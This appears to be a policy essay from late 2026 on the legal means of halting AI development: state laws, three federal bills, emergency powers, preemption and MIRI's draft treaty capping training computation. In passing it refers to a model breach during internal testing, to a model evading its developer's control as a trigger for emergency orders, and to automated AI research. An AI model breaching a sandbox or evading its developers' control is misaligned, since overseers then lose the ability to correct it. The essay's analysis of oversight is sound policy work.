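Elon Musk's xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect. It called the law an overbroad ban on speech and said it could cover harmless pictures of shirtless men or people in swimwear. According to TechSpot, xAI estimated that a company whose users made 100,000 forbidden images would owe $50 billion, a figure that assumes the maximum penalty for each image. xAI also said that its image generator, Grok Imagine, already had "rigorous protections" against undressing real people.

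Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law three times. On July 31 he denied a temporary restraining order, which would have blocked the law until the court could hold a full hearing. On September 4 he denied a preliminary injunction without considering whether xAI was likely to win, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Days later he declined to suspend the law during xAI's appeal (Miller, 2026, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*).

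Frank's main reason was that xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law, a delay that in his view "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm". He also found that the balance of harms heavily favoured the state, whose interest in curbing such images xAI did not dispute.

The finding on harm could be challenged, because the Supreme Court held in *Elrod v. Burns* (1976) that losing First Amendment freedoms even briefly is an irreparable injury. But a recent decision by the Eighth Circuit, the appeals court above Frank, supported him. In February 2026, that court refused to block Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes because a state legislator had waited 16 months to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

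On October 2 the same appeals court barred Minnesota from enforcing the nudification ban during xAI's appeal. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. The judges may have thought three months was a reasonable time to prepare a constitutional case, or they may have doubted the law itself. By early December, news outlets had not reported a decision in the appeal.

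Before anyone was fined under the law, xAI told the court that it would suspend features for users in Minnesota because it feared the penalties, according to MPR News (2026). Minnesota's penalty of $500,000 per image is a far stronger deterrent for a company of xAI's size than Brazil's fine of $9,000 a day was for Meta, because the total grows with the number of images.

### When restricting a model restricts speech

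xAI's case depends first on whether the law restricts speech at all. Courts generally treat making a picture as speech, even if nobody else sees it. They are less certain about software. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court held that computer code is speech, but that the government has more freedom to regulate what the code does than what it expresses. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a suit against Character.AI, to treat a chatbot's answers as speech. The Supreme Court has not settled the question.

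If a law does restrict speech, the government's reason for the law determines how closely a court will examine it. A law aimed at particular content must pass strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. A law with another aim, such as physical safety, faces a milder test even if it also limits some speech.

Minnesota's ban depends on what a picture shows, so a court would probably apply strict scrutiny. The state has a good argument that its interest is compelling, because the law covers only identifiable people, whom the images harm. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), by contrast, the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on computer-generated sexual images of children partly because making them need not involve any real child. xAI's better argument is overbreadth. The images of shirtless men matter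 here because a court can strike down a whole law if a substantial share of what it forbids is protected speech.

A halt to training would stop far more than Minnesota's ban does, but it would be easier to defend against a free-speech challenge. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or have it banned in the United States. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, but it used the milder test because the government was worried about China's access to Americans' data, not about what people posted. A limit on computing power, or on a model's ability to break into computers, also has an aim unrelated to what people say.

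A rule that developers need approval before releasing a model is more exposed to a First Amendment challenge. If officials withheld approval because a model could explain how to grow a pathogen, the developer would argue that the officials were censoring the model's answers in advance. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, required the censor to decide quickly and to prove its case in court. A licensing statute would therefore be safer if it set a short deadline for officials and gave developers a fast appeal.

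### SB 1047, the bill California's governor vetoed

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic AI risks, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run and every copy or modified version of the model under the developer's control. The developer would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

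SB 1047 gave no official the power to order a shutdown, so the attorney general would have had to ask a court for an injunction. Florida's attorney general did the same two years later, but without a statute written for the purpose. SB 1047 would have prohibited developers from releasing a covered model if it posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage. An unlikely risk can still be "unreasonable", so the attorney general could have shown a violation without proving that a catastrophe was probable.

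Newsom objected that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost. He argued that it would have missed smaller models that might be just as dangerous, and covered large ones regardless of their use. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that later state bills moved from liability towards transparency, partly because of the controversy over the bill. That shift led to SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

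California may take up shutdown powers again. On November 18, 2026, the state published recommendations that include authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reports that the governor-elect plans to work on the recommendations with the legislature starting in January.

### Three federal proposals

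According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the federal proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ mainly in who tests the models and in what happens if the government does nothing.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
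| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Status in early December | Revised bill | Introduced on December 3 | Discussion draft of December 2 |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Release of a new model | Allowed unless the government blocks it | Needs approval first | Has to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block it |
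| Limits on the growth of capabilities | No | No | Yes |

Trahan first introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, notes that this version would have let the government suspend a model's development as well as its deployment. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) lists civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. If a court treated a year of defying an order as one continuing violation, the developer would owe up to $365 million, about five days of OpenAI's revenue. Obernolte has not joined the revised bill, which contains no binding federal safety standards.

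The MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system. Hashim and colleagues write that it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, which is voluntary on paper. In September, Schiff had argued for legislation that would bind all AI companies and for independent monitors inside them (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

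The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Evaluators would test a model before its developer deployed it internally and before release, and developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The act also provides for civil penalties, and for emergency orders against models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", in Jacobs' words (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The commerce secretary would get the emergency power almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after first suspecting it was dangerous, so developers could release many models in those 18 months.

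The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise due process. Unless a statute sets up its own route of appeal, a company can generally challenge a federal agency's final decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge set aside a decision that is arbitrary or has too little evidence behind it. A developer seeking a preliminary injunction against the stop would have to meet the *Winter* test, which the music publishers failed, and that requirement would help to keep the stop in force.

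All three proposals will expire when Congress's two-year term ends in early January 2027 unless they pass first, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control the next Congress, but President Trump could veto whatever they pass.

### Approving, blocking and slowing

The difference between approving a model and blocking one matters most when officials are slow or unsure. A licensing rule keeps the model off the market until they decide, while a blocking power alone lets it go on sale unless they act in time. Blocking a model after release is also more disruptive, since customers have come to depend on it, and may achieve little if anyone can download it.

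Neither power would clearly have prevented the July breach of Hugging Face, which happened during internal testing. The SAFE AI Act's tests before internal deployment come closer to preventing such a breach, but evaluators would also need to check the sandbox before testing began.

According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing models, limit "the rate of growth in capabilities" of a company's models or the inputs to their development. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The nonprofits suing in San Francisco want a judge to impose much the same ban. A regulator is better placed than a judge to do so, because it can define "automated" in a rule and revise the rule as research changes.

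Inputs are easier to measure than capabilities, but a limit on inputs becomes looser as methods improve. Suppose CAISI let the computing power in a developer's largest training run double each year, while better methods made each operation three times as productive every year. The run's effective computing power would grow 2 × 3 = 6 times a year. After two years it would be 36 times larger, not the 4 times that the limit seems to allow. To hold effective growth to a doubling, CAISI would have to cut the computing power it allows by a third every year. A limit on capabilities avoids this problem, but it requires a measure that developers cannot easily game, and perplexity does not seem to be one.

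### What would trigger an emergency order

Bureau of AI objects that phrases like "serious and immediate danger" are standards of judgment, not measurements, so the official who holds the power will have to interpret them under pressure.

Anthropic offered Congress a draft bill with a more exact trigger. Politico obtained the draft in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Independent evaluators, whom developers could pay, would have 72 hours to report such a risk.

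These numbers are less precise than they look because they specify the size of the harm but not its probability. If a model had a 1% chance of causing 10,000 deaths, the expected toll would be 100, twice the threshold, but a developer's lawyers would say that harm with a 99% chance of not happening wasn't imminent. An exact trigger would also need a minimum probability, and evaluators can't reliably estimate the probability of a kind of disaster that has never happened.

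Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. This is plausible, since the draft would limit the federal power to a few extreme cases and override some state laws. An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals sensible policies that the company had advocated since June.

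### For and against a licensing power

OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. A Senate framework published by Sen. Richard Blumenthal's office proposed that an independent body license developers of general-purpose models such as GPT-4. Political opinion then turned against regulation, but the incidents of 2026 revived the idea of licensing.

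Supporters' best argument for licensing is that it makes developers, who know much more about their models than anyone else does, share that knowledge before the public bears the risk. Regulators already treat new medicines and aircraft this way. A licence requirement also applies to every developer that wants to sell in the country, which addresses OpenAI's complaint about being singled out. Rivals also avoid the antitrust risk of agreeing on limits themselves.

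About twenty advocacy groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), made a related case in a September letter to the Senate. They asked for mandatory independent audits and binding standards set by "the government, not AI companies". Two of the signatories, Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued the developers two months later.

One practical objection is that a licensing office can only be as good as its staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a proposed requirement for assessments before release "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". An understaffed office would either approve models it had not properly examined or delay harmless ones. The institute adds that with roughly five frontier developers, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.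 The SAFE AI Act would use government testers, while the other two bills would use outside organisations. The House draft that FRONTIER developed from would have given CAISI $100 million a year, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

Licensing can also protect the companies that already have licences, because a large developer can withstand a long approval process that might put a start-up out of business. A high threshold, such as SB 1047's $100 million, would exempt most start-ups but leave the gap that Newsom described.

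The most serious objection is that a government could abuse a licensing power. In August a federal judge found that the Trump administration had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it. Officials who could refuse a licence would have had a simpler way to punish the company, and could have given a safety reason that courts find hard to question. The D.C. Circuit's deference to the Pentagon in the same dispute suggests that judicial review might not be enough. Published criteria and testers who do not report to political appointees would help more. The risk of abuse is a reason to design a licensing power carefully, but emergency powers carry the same risk and usually have fewer safeguards.

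### Moratoria on data centres

Governments can also restrict the resources AI development needs, especially data centres. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a federal moratorium on new AI data centres. It would last until Congress had passed safeguards, including protections for workers, consumers and the environment.

Most such moratoria are local, because towns and counties control land use. St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year ban on new data centres in August 2025 after residents objected to a large project. At state level, a video published with *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) refers to a "one year ban on AI construction" by New York's governor, Kathy Hochul. Residents usually complain about electricity prices, water and noise, and a moratorium on those grounds doesn't depend on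 any claim that AI is dangerous.

A construction moratorium is easy to enforce because nobody can hide a building site that covers hundreds of acres, and an official can stop the work by withholding a permit. Enforcing an order against training requires inspectors who can tell what a computer is doing.

A moratorium on new data centres is a blunt and slow way to stop AI development. Existing data centres keep running, and their owners can replace old chips with faster ones. A developer that runs short of capacity can also shift it from customers to training, so a moratorium might make ChatGPT slower before it delayed the next model. If only one town or state imposes a moratorium, developers can build in another. A federal moratorium would prevent that, but developers could still build abroad unless it came with controls on exporting chips.

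### What existing emergency powers allow

A president who wanted to halt a training run without a new law would look first at two statutes.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is mainly a law for getting things made. It lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence and require companies to put government orders first. Pete Hegseth threatened in February to use it to make Anthropic supply Claude. An administration could try to halt a training run by assigning the developer's chips to government work, but the act allows control of the civilian market only for scarce materials essential to defence. It is better suited to collecting information. President Biden used it in 2023 to order developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

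The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) lets a president block transactions in property in which a foreign country or person has an interest, once he has declared an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison, a much heavier penalty than any fine in the three bills. A president could use the act to keep Americans from doing business with DeepSeek, or to stop a US cloud company from renting chips to a Chinese developer.

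The act is a poor fit for an American company training a model in Texas, because the threat would come from inside the country. The government might point to the company's foreign investors, though a court would probably see that as a pretext. The act also exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied on that exemption when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. A developer could argue that a model's answers, or even a downloadable model, are informational materials too.

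Without a statute, a president has little legal authority to halt AI development. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorised it. Representative Ted Lieu's bill of July 2026 would authorise the Department of Homeland Security to order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Lieu and his co-sponsors unveiled the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach.

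### How federal law could override state stops

Federal law overrides state law when the two conflict, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. Lawyers call this preemption, and it could end many of the state bans and lawsuits that now come closest to stopping AI.

The first big attempt to stop states from regulating AI came in 2025, when Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes how a Senate committee rewrote the plan to make compliance a condition of receiving certain federal broadband money. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself.

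Later drafts offered federal safety rules in exchange for preempting state laws. The House draft of June 2026 would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years. It would also have let the federal government freeze a state's lawsuit against a developer by filing its own case, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but concluded that preemption would make it do more harm than good. In September, Senate negotiators were still combining a power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

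None of the three December proposals preempts stronger state laws. Obernolte's side still has an argument, since uniform rules would be cheaper for developers. Without them, a national product can differ from state to state, as eWeek's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* points out about Grok's restrictions in Minnesota. But people who want AI stopped can seek a law in each of the fifty states, which matters as long as Congress has passed nothing.

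The wording of a federal preemption clause would determine which state bans and lawsuits survive. A clause covering the "development" of models would threaten Florida's demand that OpenAI build no new models without guardrails. It would probably not affect Minnesota's ban, because that law concerns what users can do with a finished product. A clause could also block lawsuits without mentioning them. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on state "requirements" for cigarette advertising also blocked some claims for damages, because a duty enforced by a court is a requirement too. A nuisance suit against an AI developer could fail for the same reason.

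A federal licence would raise the problem again, even without a preemption clause, because a developer could argue that no state may stop a model the federal government has approved. The Supreme Court has ruled both ways on whether federal approval blocks claims under state law. It barred claims over an approved heart catheter because the medical device statute expressly preempts state requirements (*Riegel v. Medtronic*, 2008), but it later let a patient sue over the label of a drug that the Food and Drug Administration had approved (*Wyeth v. Levine*, 2009). If Congress wants states to keep the power to stop approved models, the safest course is to say so in the licensing law.

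## A draft treaty to halt the training of more capable models

An American licensing law could keep a foreign developer's model off the US market, but it could not stop the developer from training it. A treaty could, if enough governments joined and enforced it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, drafted an example of such a treaty, with fifteen articles, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.

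Under MIRI's draft treaty, people could keep using existing models, but developers would have to stop training more capable ones, including models they never meant to release. Most of the American and European rules do not cover such unreleased models. Because a treaty binds states, each member would have to pass its own laws to bind its companies.

The United States and China would govern the agreement through an Executive Council, which would at first have no other members and would decide by consensus. A technical body would handle inspections and adjust the limits, and either country could veto its actions.

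### What the draft bans

The limits depend on how many arithmetic operations a training run uses.

| Training run | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10²² operations | No report or approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³, to train an existing model further | Banned |

A developer in the middle band would have to show the technical body its code and data, and use only methods from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. If the model then showed worrying abilities or behaviour, the technical body could order a pause and would decide when training could resume. In 2026, OpenAI made both decisions itself.

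The technical body could also allow exceptions, even above 10²⁴ operations, for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

### How to estimate a training run

Engineers can estimate the computation before a run starts. If a model has *N* parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and trains on *D* tokens, the total number of operations *C* is roughly

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

To predict a token, the computer uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion training tokens:

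6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.01 × 10²⁴

This run would exceed the legal limit by less than 1%. With 2.3 trillion tokens, it would take 9.7 × 10²³ operations, and the inspectors could approve it. The formula is too rough to settle a case this close, so they would need the actual count of operations from the computers' records.

Meta trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens. That took about 8.4 × 10²³ operations, which falls in the draft treaty's monitored band. Meta trained a Llama 3 model of the same size on about 15 trillion tokens, which would put that model at about six times the limit.

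Some models use only a few of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, close to the figure in the draft. Counting all the parameters would make the total 18 times too high.

The proposed ban starts at a tenth of the training computation at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and a hundredth of SB 1047's threshold. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded that limit by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues set it that low because nobody knows how much computation produces a dangerous model and they expected training methods to improve.

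### What inspectors could see

An inspector can't tell from outside a building what its computers are doing, so the draft starts by regulating the chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. The table uses the draft's assumptions about chip speed.

| Cluster (in H100s) | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | When authorities would have registered such clusters |
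| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

(The last entry conflicts with the draft's Article V, which gives members 120 days to find and consolidate every covered cluster.)

The largest clusters are hard to hide because they need big power lines and give off heat that satellites can detect. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find clusters of 10,000 chips but may have quite a difficult time finding clusters of fewer than 100. New chips are easier to track than old ones because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns.

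Inside a declared facility, inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the operator's declared work to check that the results match. They could also require slow connections between chips, since training needs far more communication between chips than running a finished model does. If none of this gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Scher (2025) acknowledged in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that verifying compliance is hard, particularly distinguishing harmless AI work from dangerous work.

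Members could also ask for a challenge inspection of a suspected secret site, with access within 24 hours. The draft is weakest here because the Executive Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft models these inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. Scher and colleagues rely on the two countries' spies and on protected whistleblowers to compensate for this. That may work for a large data centre but is less promising for a small project inside a military base.

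### Better methods and the ban on research

A fixed threshold, like the input limits that the SAFE AI Act would allow, permits more capable models as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach the same ability falls threefold every year. If that continued under the agreement, a model that took 10²⁴ operations to train at the start could be matched two years later with about a ninth as many.

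| Years after the start | Operations needed for the same ability | Time on 16 H100s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |

Soon after the fourth year, anyone could train such a model on unmonitored chips without reporting it. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed about sevenfold.

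The head of the technical body could lower the limits immediately for 30 days if waiting would be dangerous, and the Council could extend the change. But lower limits would require monitoring smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research into more efficient ways to train general-purpose models, ways to spread training over many small sites, and better AI chips. Members would have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching prohibited research. Work on applications such as drug discovery could continue.

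To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make this feasible. They admit that a handful of people with ordinary computers could develop an alternative approach to AI without being noticed.

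In the United States, the ban on publishing and teaching would face a much harder First Amendment challenge than Minnesota's law on fake nudes. The closest precedent is from 1979, when the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. That precedent is inconclusive because the government dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

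### Disputes, sanctions and force

A member accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. In that time, 100,000 H100s could perform more than 40 times the banned amount of computation. The procedure can settle suspicions about past conduct, but it is too slow to stop a run in progress, which would depend on the inspectors already at the site.

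If the Executive Council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the member give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". These include cyberattacks on AI projects, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. A single member could also take such action if it had credible evidence that another country was trying to build superintelligence or was about to. Except in emergencies, it would first have to try milder measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It would have to limit civilian harm, state publicly what would end the action, and stop once the threat was gone. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

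These sanctions could deter a small country. They are far less credible against the United States or China, because either could veto a finding against itself, and the other would then have to consider attacking a nuclear power. Scher and colleagues argue that openly threatening force strengthens deterrence, and that a written rule can also restrain misuse.

The legal basis is doubtful too. The draft cites the right to self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not one. In 1981 the Security Council condemned Israel for bombing an Iraqi nuclear reactor that Israel considered a future threat. The promise not to retaliate would also not bind a country outside the agreement. If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related text, admits that its drafters are "not well-versed in international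 law".

### If a major power stays out or leaves

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They propose denying nonmembers AI chips and the machines to make them, while letting members keep both under supervision.

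This could work against a latecomer that has to import its chips. It would not work against China, which makes some AI chips itself and, by the draft's estimate, has probably also received between 100,000 and a million smuggled H100s. The authors accept that no agreement is viable without both the United States and China. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily sign, so they suggest that it accept inspections through a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

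A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and it could still face Protective Actions afterwards. A government determined to build superintelligence would be unlikely to comply. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. The paper mentions a stronger option, not included in the draft, in which each superpower could permanently shut down the other's chips by remote control.

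### When the halt would end

The agreement has no end date, and none of its articles sets a condition for resuming training. In the accompanying paper, Scher and colleagues suggest several: years of success in alignment research (work on making AI pursue the goals people intend), agreement among experts that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring. They expect meeting these conditions might take decades.

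Allowing for what researchers learn is sensible, but these conditions are nearly as hard to test as the proof of alignment that some US states want from OpenAI. The United States and China would both have to agree to raise the limits, so either could keep the halt in place after the other thought it safe to resume.

### Objections to the halt

Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. The MIRI authors largely agree and would rather limit capabilities, but they note that nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Computation is probably the best measure available for a ban that has to apply before training, though any threshold will always be partly a guess.

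In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), written before the MIRI draft, Nora Belrose objected that alignment researchers learn by working with advanced models, so a pause would slow the research it is meant to allow time for. She also warned that computing power would build up during a pause and cause a sudden jump in capabilities when it ended. The draft partly addresses this buildup by letting the Executive Council cap chip production. Alignment researchers could still study existing models during a pause, and the break-ins of 2026 suggest that these have plenty of unsolved problems. But if the most important failures appear only in more capable models, decades of studying old ones may not help much.

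Critics may also worry that governments would abuse the power to track researchers and computers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because whoever built an aligned superintelligence first could gain unrivalled power. That reply applies only if someone manages to align a superintelligence, which they think is unlikely on the current path.

A newer problem is that the draft is based on the technology of 2025. It controls training but lets people run existing models freely, on the assumption that those models could do little to advance AI research. Its authors warned that once models could substantially automate that research, governments would have to control their use as well, with more invasive monitoring. By late 2026, OpenAI's models wrote much of the code for their successors, so a treaty signed then would probably have needed those controls from the start.

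### What governments had agreed by December 2026

The United States and China agreed in May 2026 to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). After President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, they announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. Neither statement limits what anyone may train, and the two are nearly identical, except that the American one uses President Trump's preferred name for the technology, "super intelligence".

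The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They differed on what should follow. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

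US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). This is the most specific commitment, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how it would work. The commitment would restrict how armies use finished systems, but not how developers train new ones. Bessent also said that American developers had to keep their technological lead, which the MIRI draft would require them to give up.

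Scher and colleagues outline one path to a halt, which they call hypothetical. Governments would first make joint declarations, then set up secure communication channels and give advance notice of large training runs, and only then negotiate a ban. The incident channel fits the second stage, but neither government has promised notice of training runs.

On November 23, at the close of an AI safety summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework within a year to manage AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He cannot require any country to take part, and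 his proposal, like the companies' Paris Call, would not halt training.

The next day he asked the Security Council for common methods to evaluate and verify the risks of frontier AI, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported. A halt would also need such methods, along with inspectors who could find undeclared chips, because testing the models that developers submit would not uncover a hidden data centre.
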